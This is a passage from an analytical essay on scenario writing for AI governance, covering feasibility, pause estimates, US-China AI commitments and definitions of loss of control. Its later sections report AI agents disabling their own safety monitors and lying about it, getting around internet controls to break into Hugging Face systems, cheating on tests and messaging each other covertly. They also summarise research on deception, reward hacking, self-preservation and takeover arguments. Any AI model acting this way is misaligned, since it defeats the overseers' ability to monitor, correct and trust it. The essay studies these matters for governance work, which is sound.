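Feasibility in this sense concerns only the last term, the chance that an attempt would succeed. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* criticises this approach for missing the obstacles that stop people from trying. A president who would lose office for proposing inspections may never propose them, however well they would work. With treaties, the obstacle is often what each government expects of the other. If each would try only when it expected the other to, both might do nothing even though a joint attempt would probably succeed. A scenario writer should therefore estimate both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it would succeed, and explain what would make one government move first.

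Silva's *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* defends the two-dimensional account against four criticisms, including the claims that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false and that the account neglects the limits of what people know. Both criticisms matter for AI even if the account survives them. If engineers don't know whether inspectors could tell a forbidden training run from ordinary customer traffic, they don't know how hard the constraint is, and the scenario's writer may need a version for each possibility.

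### How climate researchers score feasibility

Climate researchers have a similar problem, because a computer model can produce a path to low emissions that no government could follow. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin et al., 2021) assesses the scenarios behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's special report on 1.5°C of warming. It uses 24 indicators in five dimensions: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. Each indicator has thresholds between levels of concern, based on historical data and earlier research. For example, a scenario scores badly in any decade when it needs a technology to spread much faster than comparable ones ever have.

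Brutschin and colleagues found that institutional constraints, which such scenarios often leave out, were a major source of concern. They also found that cutting emissions early caused more disruption at first, but delaying cuts led to larger and longer-lasting concerns later in the century.

Scoring each dimension separately at each date would also work for AI governance. The inspection treaty might score well on technology, since huge data centres are hard to hide, and badly on institutions, since the Senate might reject it. The same trade-off over time probably applies. An early treaty has to pass before most voters are worried, while a late one may have to control computing power that has become cheap and widespread.

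The thresholds are harder to transfer. Energy researchers have decades of figures on how fast countries build and close power stations, but nobody has figures for AGI treaties. Other treaties give only a wide range of times between signing and taking effect. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect less than 16 months after governments first signed it in 1987. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not taken effect. A scenario that allows two years is near the fast end of this range.

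An average score could also hide the most important problem, because a proposal that scores well on technology and cost can still fail if the Senate rejects it.

### Glenn's three demands

Glenn wanted AGI governance to keep pace with the technology, be enforceable everywhere and exist before AGI does. He thought meeting all three demands at once looked impossible, but he still argued for trying.

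None of the three demands breaks a law of nature, so calling them impossible is too strong unless they contradict one another. If each had a 20% chance of being met, given that the ones before it were met, the chance of meeting all three would be 0.8%.

Some of Glenn's other claims do put the demands in conflict. He expects governments to need ten years or more to agree on rules, design the institutions and start using them. He offers this delay as reassurance to people who fear that regulation would stifle AGI, because developers would have that time before anyone could enforce the rules. But he also cites experts who expected AGI within ten years, and if he and they are both right, AGI will arrive before governance is in place.

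Keeping pace with AGI raises a similar problem. In Glenn's optimistic sketch, a UN agency uses an AGI to improve the governance system, because only an AGI can keep up with other AGIs. But the agency has to exist before there is any AGI to help it. It could start with people and narrower software and add an AGI later, but it would then be slowest when the first AGI appeared. Glenn thinks the initial conditions of AGI strongly influence whether superintelligence benefits humanity, which would make this the worst time for the agency to be slow.

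Glenn argues for enforcing AGI rules everywhere because an AGI built outside them could eventually become destructive. The rules therefore have to reach everyone who could build one. This may be easier than it sounds. If building an AGI takes an enormous data centre, a few governments could cover most of the danger, though not if a cheap computer is enough.

Glenn's comparison with the Moon landing shows that people can be wrong about what is impossible, but he chose an example that succeeded. Other things that looked impossible, such as perpetual motion machines, are impossible. The Moon landing also needed only one government to pay for it, and that government could postpone a launch and didn't need any rival to open its laboratories.

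His better argument is that without governance, the development of superintelligence is left to chance. An attempt at governance is worth making if *pV* is greater than *C*, where *p* is how much the attempt raises the chance of avoiding disaster, *V* is the value of avoiding it, and *C* is the cost of the attempt. Even a small *p* can justify the attempt when *V* is enormous.

But this argument applies to every serious proposal for preventing the same disaster. Suppose a treaty that meets all three demands would raise the chance of avoiding disaster by one percentage point, and an agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips and AI would raise it by five. If diplomats have time for only one, they should choose the smaller agreement. *C* also includes any harm from failure, such as ten years of talks that governments use as an excuse to postpone their own laws. Glenn's argument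 therefore supports trying something, but only weakly supports insisting on all three demands at once. He is more flexible in his recommendations, where he suggests that the European Union write its own treaty text first to speed up agreement elsewhere.

### The dispute over a pause

Slowing AI development would make two of Glenn's demands easier to meet, because there would be less to keep up with and more time to prepare. David Wood, who helped write the Millennium Project's 22 questions, has come to think that a pause matters more than working out how to govern AGI as it arrives. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), he gave a ballpark estimate of two-thirds for the chance that the world will pause its rush to AGI.

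One commenter replied that a pause, however desirable, had a probability of 0.01. Wood's estimate amounts to odds of 2 to 1 in favour and the commenter's to 99 to 1 against, a difference of a factor of almost 200. People who have read much the same news seldom disagree by that much about a well-defined event. The replies show several premises on which the two could differ.

| Question | Wood | Commenters |
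|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop? | Mainly those with enough computing power to reach AGI first | Every organisation, or the pause is not global |
| Can governments make them stop? | Yes, given enough public or political will | Some developers are ungovernable |
| Where is the line? | Hard to draw, but people have made a start | Developers will keep improving AI until it becomes AGI |
| Will governments want a pause? | Probably, once they recognise the danger | One considers a pause desirable but very unlikely |

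Wood's answer to the claim that some developers are ungovernable begins "Given sufficient public will and/or political will", so it is a claim about feasibility. Someone who doubts that this will is going to appear could accept the claim completely and still put the probability of a pause at 0.01.

The commenter gave no breakdown of the figure. It could come from a 2% chance that governments try and a 50% chance that they succeed if they do, or from a 50% chance that they try and a 2% chance that they then succeed. Someone with the first view should work on persuading politicians, and someone with the second should work on ways to detect cheating. For Wood's estimate to be right, both chances have to be at least two-thirds.

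Wood lists five steps that he believes a pause needs. People have to make the risk undeniable, identify bottlenecks such as the supply of advanced chips, and set up independent monitoring with remote shutdown. They also have to show that humanity can get the benefits of superintelligence more safely this way, and be willing to start with small agreements. If all five steps are necessary, a two-thirds chance overall requires an average probability of about 92% for each step, given the ones before it. An average of 40% gives almost exactly the commenter's 0.01. Wood did not calculate his estimate this way, and a bad enough accident might make some of the steps unnecessary. Still, people could discuss the gap between 92% and 40% step by step.

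The time frame also matters, because governments have far more opportunities to agree on a pause by 2045 than by 2028. Wood's diagram of outcomes runs to 2045, although he thinks the decisive events could come much sooner. The commenter gave no date.

Wood cites the 1980s as a precedent, when fear of a nuclear winter helped to change attitudes in Washington and Moscow. The superpowers later signed important agreements, but these limited weapons that both sides already had and could count. A pause on AGI would have to stop something that nobody has built yet. Wood also says he is pessimistic about the UN General Assembly ever paying enough attention to AGI. His two-thirds estimate must therefore depend largely on governments acting by some other route, and the cooperation of the United States and China matters most.

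### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit in Washington, both governments published the same two commitments on AI, to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both and gives November as the date of the next exchange in the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes them from a White House fact sheet.

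The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Shortly before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

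The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and it does not mention AI.

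The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the boldest claim when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

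Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later said "no major military operation" would start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The White House was more careful in November 2024, when it published a narrower understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

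Trump also said things that count against a pause. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the country was at least a year ahead of China and did not want to open up its technology. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that he then told a press conference the two countries could set up safeguards together, while he kept the limits on chip exports.

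These contacts are good evidence that both governments are willing to talk and to warn each other about accidents. They are also evidence against mutual inspection in the near future, because inspection would give the other side access to what Trump wants to keep closed.

The dialogue and Trump's refusal to slow down are weaker evidence about a pause than either side might hope. Suppose governments that will eventually agree to a pause had a 90% chance of starting a dialogue by now, and governments that never will had a 60% chance. The dialogue then multiplies the odds of a pause by 1.5, which raises Wood's estimate from about 67% to 75% and the commenter's from 1% to 1.5%. Trump's refusal lowers both estimates, but it is one president's policy, and his term ends in January 2029.

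A scenario writer can use the written commitments as established starting points. She can attribute Bessent's account to him, but should list it as an assumption if a later step depends on China keeping the agreement. Unpublished documents may also exist, but a scenario that relies on them should list that as an assumption too.

### Why detail misleads

A scenario about the inspection treaty might have ten steps, from the first scare to the first inspection. If each step has an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even at 90% per step, it is only about 35%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily conclude that the whole story will probably happen.

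The 11% is the chance of one path to the treaty, which could also come about in other ways. Four mutually exclusive paths, each about as likely as this one, would bring the total to about 43%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each produced a total of about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. Silver later accepted that he had judged Trump's chances badly, though one surprise does not prove an estimate wrong. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should rise.

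A critic can also make any scenario look unlikely by splitting its steps into smaller ones. If the critic splits a step with an 80% chance into two, each half needs a chance of about 89% to keep the total at 80%. Giving each half 80% instead lowers the total to 64% without any new evidence.

### What experiments have found

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler one it contains. This is an error, because two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen.

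In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". Critics reply that some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist.

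That reply is weaker against another of their experiments, which is closer to scenario writing. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric means, which keep a few large guesses from dominating, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could reinterpret one by comparing it with the other. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which apparently made the break easier to believe.

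Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In a health survey problem, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A scenario writer could likewise ask a panel to imagine 100 worlds that begin like ours and estimate in how many both countries ratify the treaty.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock (2005) tested how working through several scenarios affects experts' probability estimates. He asked experts to estimate the probabilities of a set of futures for Canada and Japan, including whether Canada would break up, and then to consider in detail how each could come about. The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the exercise, the totals were well above that because the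 experts had raised their estimates for futures they could now picture without lowering the others enough to compensate.

The effect was stronger among those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in his wider study of 284 experts, but their open-mindedness seems to have made them too willing to believe each new story, so choosing a thoughtful panel does not solve the problem.

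People usually give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate an uncertain quantity, but other experiments have found that scenarios can widen them. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) found that participants who read conflicting scenarios also gave wider ranges, but that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts.

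Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied practitioners instead of students in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*. Scenarios did not generally reduce the experts' confidence. The experts judged an investment more or less favourably depending on how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered, though seeing several scenarios made them favour more flexible investments.

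These results are compatible, because a scenario can remind people that the future might differ from what they expect and still make them overestimate the probability of the particular future it describes. A writer who consults a panel can guard against that overestimate by collecting estimates before anyone reads a scenario, showing at least two conflicting scenarios, and requiring the final probabilities to add up to 100%.

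### The reply that scenarios are not probabilities

Many scenario writers would answer that the multiplication is irrelevant because they never offered a probability. GO-Science argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by calculating probabilities or collecting more data.

A scenario can be useful without being probable when its purpose is to find a weakness. If a treaty contains no penalty for refusing an inspection, a scenario about a refusal reveals the gap even if that exact scenario has a 1% chance of happening. The drafters can add a penalty without first agreeing on the odds.

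The argument for setting likelihood aside is less convincing when somebody has to choose between precautions. Suppose an agency can afford more inspectors or a larger legal team, but not both. Inspectors help if companies hide data centres, and lawyers help if governments refuse entry. The agency's director cannot choose sensibly without some view of which problem is more likely, and if she avoids the question, she may simply prepare for the more vivid scenario. Scenario writers also make rough judgements of likelihood when they exclude combinations of factors they find implausible.

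Telling readers that a scenario is not a prediction may not stop them from overestimating its likelihood. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1982 experiment, mentioning an invasion of Poland in the question raised forecasters' estimates, even though nobody had told them an invasion was likely. However, the experiment asked for probabilities, so it does not show what readers do when nobody asks for them. Researchers could test whether the warning works by giving one group a full scenario with the usual warning and another group a single sentence describing its ending, then asking both how likely the ending is.

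Decision-makers can often manage without an exact probability by working out the threshold at which their decision would change. If 50 more inspectors cost $10 million a year and a hidden data centre would cause $1 billion of damage, the inspectors are worth hiring if they cut the yearly chance of that damage by more than one percentage point. Experts who disagree about whether the reduction is three points or ten may still agree that it is more than one.

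## Loss of control as an outcome

Experts can't estimate how likely loss of control is unless they agree on what it means, and they often don't. Some definitions include an AI agent ignoring an instruction, while others exclude almost everything less severe than a catastrophe. Whoever writes the worst of the three outcome branches must first choose a definition, because that choice determines which failures the governance model must prevent.

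### Definitions and degrees

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It covers active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, but not passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer direct it.

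*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds. It lists research priorities that came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Under its definition, people have lost control when there is "no clear path to regaining control".

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report used the same phrase. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it left unclear whether people have lost control if they could regain it only with great difficulty and expense. Under the 2026 wording, this case counts as loss of control.

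The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's database after someone had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole EU market.

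Their own scheme divides loss of control into degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They classified these 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence concerns the harm as well as the AI system, because switching off a system that has released a virus does not stop the virus.

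The scheme has three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which Stix and colleagues adapted from the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

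Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues therefore use the term "loss of control" only for the Bounded and Strict degrees.

The scheme has a weakness that matters for governance. Each scenario's score on both scales comes from the same estimate of damage, *D*, in dollars:

score = 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62 for both severity and persistence, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71 for both. No scenario can score high on one scale and low on the other, so a disaster that ends in an hour gets the same scores as an equally expensive one that nobody can stop for a year. A governance model has to prevent the hour-long disaster because there is no time to respond, but it could still limit the year-long one. Scenario writers should therefore judge severity and persistence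 separately.

### Hard cases

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent switches off a monitor, and staff notice the same day | No | No | Deviation |
| An AI system destroys $50 billion worth of bank records in an hour, then obeys an order to shut down | Probably not | Probably not | Bounded |
| Copies of an AI system run on servers that nobody can find, but have done no harm so far | Yes | Yes | No degree fits |
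| Ministries hand decisions to AI systems and cannot take them back | Fits the wording, but they treat it separately | Yes | Out of scope |
| A few people control powerful AI, and everyone else has lost influence | No | No | Out of scope |

OpenAI disclosed two real incidents that were contained within a day. In October 2026, one of its coding agents switched off alerts meant for the security team (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Another removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened (Mynavi News, *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除*, 2026) and listed no outside parties as affected (Ghaffary, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, 2026). These incidents were Deviations, but an incident contained quickly can still be serious, as the destroyed bank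 records show.

Institutions can also give up control willingly. Suppose a government lets AI systems set pensions, assign hospital beds and run the power grid, and the officials who used to do this work retire. The systems never resist an order. But by 2040, switching them off would stop pension payments and cut off power, and nobody understands them well enough to change them. Regaining control would be extremely difficult and disruptive, so a scenario writer should count this as loss of control. Otherwise, a governance model could look successful because no AI system disobeyed, even though people had lost control of them.

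It is harder to say when this kind of loss happens. Stix and colleagues warn that people may be unable to identify when they lost control. A scenario writer needs a date, and one option is the point at which the legislature can no longer change an important decision and have the change carried out without intolerable consequences.

If a small group controls the AI systems, they are still under human control. This may be terrible for everyone else, but the scenario belongs in a branch where humans keep control and the governance model fails in other ways. The scenario writer should check that the group's control is real. If the systems give the group false reports and ignore its orders, the group has lost control too, even if it believes otherwise.

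OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 is harder to classify. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, during internal tests of hacking skills, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents had begun leaving one another unauthorised messages on 12 May. An internal team saw signs of this later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not grasp its significance. A security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, led OpenAI to the cause. The company then stopped the tests, isolated the main model and delayed other training.

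For part of that time, nobody was directing the agents. But OpenAI regained control within days of the alert and at a bearable cost, so the incident does not meet the 2026 definition. It was a Deviation unless it caused more than $1.4 billion of damage, which nothing in OpenAI's account suggests.

OpenAI did not disclose every incident itself. Its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). The company said the incident resembled others it had already shared, and that the industry lacked a standard for such disclosures. A governance model that relies on developers to report their own incidents could therefore miss some, even if no developer breaks a rule.

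### What the branch must specify

A loss-of-control branch can only teach readers something about a governance model if it answers five questions:

1. What can the AI systems do?
2. Why do they act against their developers' wishes?
3. Which part of the governance model should have prevented this?
4. Why did that part fail?
5. Why did attempts to regain control fail?

"The AI was superintelligent" is a poor description of a system's capabilities, because it lets the system do whatever the writer wants for the plot. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that a writer can choose from, including deceiving people, carrying out long plans, evading oversight and making copies of itself. A system that can deceive its testers but not copy itself poses a different problem from one that can copy itself but not hide.

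A system might act against its developers' wishes for several reasons. Somebody may instruct it to. Its developers may have rewarded the wrong thing, so that it learns to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Or it may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Stix and colleagues also include malfunctions, which could happen even if researchers knew how to give AI the right goals.

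The cause of a loss of control affects which safeguards could work. Background checks on staff might stop a saboteur from giving an AI system a harmful instruction, but they would not prevent a badly chosen reward.

OpenAI gives unusually specific reasons for its July incident. Its agents cheated on tests, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

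The October incidents have no such explanation yet. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered keeping the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI does not know whether this was excessive obedience or a tendency to avoid monitoring. A scenario writer can use either explanation but has to state which one the scenario assumes.

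### Why the failed safeguard matters

Suppose a writer answers only the questions about capabilities, motives and recovery:

*In 2031 a company trains an AI system that has learned to get high scores by any means. It deceives its testers and copies itself to servers in five countries. When governments notice, they find that removing the copies would mean shutting down most of the world's cloud computing.*

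The same events could happen under the invented licensing agency, under Bostrom's open global investment model or under no governance model at all. The story might persuade readers that AI is dangerous, but it gives them no reason to prefer one model over another or to change any model's rules.

The branches differ once the writer adds the safeguard and the reason it failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to look for reasons. It uses a method from safety engineering that treats a system as a set of controllers, the things they control and the information that passes between them. A controller's action can go wrong in four ways. The controller may not take it when it is needed, take it when it isn't needed, take it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.

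Barrett and colleagues analyse the people who control a single AI system in operation and leave out the regulators above them. But the same four failures can occur in a treaty organisation. The examples here are invented.

| Governance model | Safeguard | Why it fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | The director can order a stop | The host government has to consent first, so she never gives the order | Let her act at once and face a review afterwards |
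| Open global investment | The host government can forbid a release | It does so a week after the release, when the copies already exist | Require approval before release |
| Off Switch and Halt | A coalition halts training worldwide | It lifts the halt after three months, before anyone has found the cause | Allow a restart only once somebody has found it |
| Threat of Sabotage | A rival state disrupts dangerous projects | It attacks a safe project by mistake and disables the monitors that kept the system under control | Make states share their evidence before they act |

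Each of these failures points to a rule that somebody could change, which the short story about 2031 did not.

Scenario writers can draw on real incidents for failures they might not invent. Mynavi News reports that neither of the October incidents reached OpenAI's highest severity level, so its systems did not stop the agents automatically. An agency could have the same problem if its emergency powers applied only to disasters and the first sign of one was a missing alert. Barrett and colleagues expect failures of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. They also point out that an accident can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. In a treaty organisation, for example, the inspectors might file an accurate report on time, but the council might not read it until its next scheduled meeting,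 two months too late.

The July incident also shows why a scenario needs to explain separately how recovery succeeds or fails. Isolation failed and detection was slow, but OpenAI still regained control. A scenario based on the incident would end in loss of control only if the writer added something that defeated the response, such as a working copy of the model running on computers that OpenAI could not reach.

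Some people will object that the details of one safeguard's failure hardly matter, because a sufficiently capable AI system would defeat any safeguard. If they are right, every governance model that allows someone to build such a system shares this failure. That would be an argument for models that prevent anyone from building it, and the scenario branch should explain how the system came to exist despite the rules.

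### How good is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated the evidence for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They used 19 studies, some of which covered several properties. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the property it was supposed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They gave scores of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

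A study's evidence counted as speculative if it received even one "insufficient" score, weak if its scores were mostly cautious, and strong if they were mostly reasonable. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies for each property and estimated how the ratings would change if the judges were stricter or more generous.

| Property | Studies for / against | Rating | Stricter judges | More generous judges |
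|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
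| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious flaws, not that the property is unlikely. No study scored "reasonable" on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would release an AI system onto the internet to see whether it could spread. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

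The ratings cannot be combined into a rating for loss of control itself, because nobody knows how the properties interact. The July agents did serious harm without copying themselves to new computers, so a scenario does not need all eight properties.

Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, also thought that existing systems could not cause loss of control. They described a laboratory test in which models, told to achieve a goal at all costs, disabled a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. But they found that AI agents failed at long tasks and could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world.

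The two assessments differ on situational awareness, which is an AI system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. Uuk and colleagues rate the property weakly implausible, partly because models may only be remembering published tests from their training data. If so, the invented agency's inspectors could respond by keeping their tests secret. But secrecy will not help if models can work out from other clues that they are being tested, and a dangerous system might then pass every inspection.

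Parts of both assessments are now out of date. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to remove. METR expected the agents' ability to do so to increase substantially within months. The companies could withdraw without explanation and remove non-public details from the report, which limits what outsiders can check.

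In the July incident, agents worked together for days, got around restrictions and broke into another company's systems, which weakens the February judgement that AI systems could not combine such abilities outside a laboratory. The October incidents resemble the laboratory test of disabled oversight, except that these agents were doing ordinary coding work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Accounts of such incidents are often too brief to show why the agents acted as they did. Together, the incidents make reward hacking and evasion of oversight much harder to dismiss as products of artificial experiments, but they provide far less evidence that an AI system could survive a determined effort to remove it.

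### Those who think the outcome likely

People who expect loss of control mostly rely on arguments about future systems, which weak evidence from 2025 does not refute. Uuk and colleagues summarise several. Dung argues that humanity will permanently lose power to AI by 2100, using four premises:

- People can build AI systems capable of taking power.
- They will build them, because no country or company can stop the others.
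- Some of these systems will have the wrong goals, because giving AI the right ones is extremely difficult.
- Those systems will try to take power, because power helps with almost any goal.

Cotra argues that ordinary training could teach an AI system to appear obedient until it had the chance to take over. She thinks this is the likely result unless developers take specific countermeasures.

Stix and colleagues give no probability but think it highly likely that society will eventually face a loss-of-control threat. Companies and governments have strong incentives to give capable AI systems more access and more important work. Once the systems have enough of both, a single case of wrong goals or a serious malfunction could create such a threat. Stix and colleagues think that testing, monitoring and emergency plans could keep the threat from becoming an actual loss of control.

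Opponents reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both sides can cite the July incident, in which monitoring missed the agents' activity for weeks but caught it before they caused a catastrophe.

Someone can accept several of these arguments and still consistently believe that a particular governance model would work. Cotra's conclusion depends on the absence of countermeasures, and a governance model could require them. Dung's second premise depends on countries and companies failing to restrain one another, which an effective treaty would change.

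### Writing the branch while experts disagree

A writer can leave this dispute unsettled and look for the least capable AI system that would defeat the governance model. She first tests the governance model against agents like those of July 2026, then adds one ability at a time, such as deceiving inspectors or copying itself to new computers, until the governance model fails. If agents that already exist can defeat it, even a sceptic about superintelligence has to take the branch seriously. If it fails only against a system with abilities that nobody has yet observed, the writer should list those abilities as assumptions on which the branch depends.

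A scenario writer can also change the cause of the loss of control while keeping the safeguard the same. In one version, the AI system hides a dangerous goal from inspectors. In another, it has no such goal, but a fault makes it keep sending destructive commands to power stations. If the agency's stop order arrives too late in both versions, readers can agree that the agency is too slow without agreeing about whether AI systems will ever scheme. If the order arrives too late only when the system is deceptive, that result depends on the disputed claim about scheming, and experts on deception should review it.

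How much a scenario reveals also depends on the degree of loss. Extinction leaves nobody to attempt a recovery, and it looks the same whichever governance model failed. A severe case of Bounded loss of control is usually more informative because people are still trying to respond. Officials might have to choose between leaving the AI system running and switching off the networks that hospitals and banks depend on. The writer can then show who has the authority to make that choice, how long they take and what they lack. If a governance model relies entirely on preventing the first failure, the writer may have little response to describe.

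## Mixed success and plausible success

A governance model can keep AI under human control and still fail many of the people it was meant to protect. A scenario writer has to say exactly how it fails them, because "some things went well and others did not" describes almost any ending.

### What makes a success mixed

An ending counts as a mixed success only if humans keep control until the end date and the writer can name at least one stated aim that the model meets and one that it seriously fails to meet. "The agency had its problems" is too vague. "The agency inspects every large data centre, but 140 countries have no say over the systems that price their food imports" is better because it identifies a specific failure that the agency's supporters have to answer for.

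Because this definition judges a model by its own aims, it favours models with modest aims. A moratorium meant only to prevent extinction would count as a complete success even if it delayed a cancer treatment by 30 years. Before writing the scenario, the author should ask the model's supporters what other outcomes they would be ashamed to see, and add avoiding those outcomes to the list of aims.

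Mixed success can take at least four forms.

| Form | What works | Serious failure | How it could get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, but a few hold the power | Only inspected companies build advanced AI | Two governments decide who may use it | They use AI to make their position permanent |
| Safe, but people miss the benefits | Nobody runs a dangerous system | Patients wait decades for treatments | Voters turn against the rules and a government leaves |
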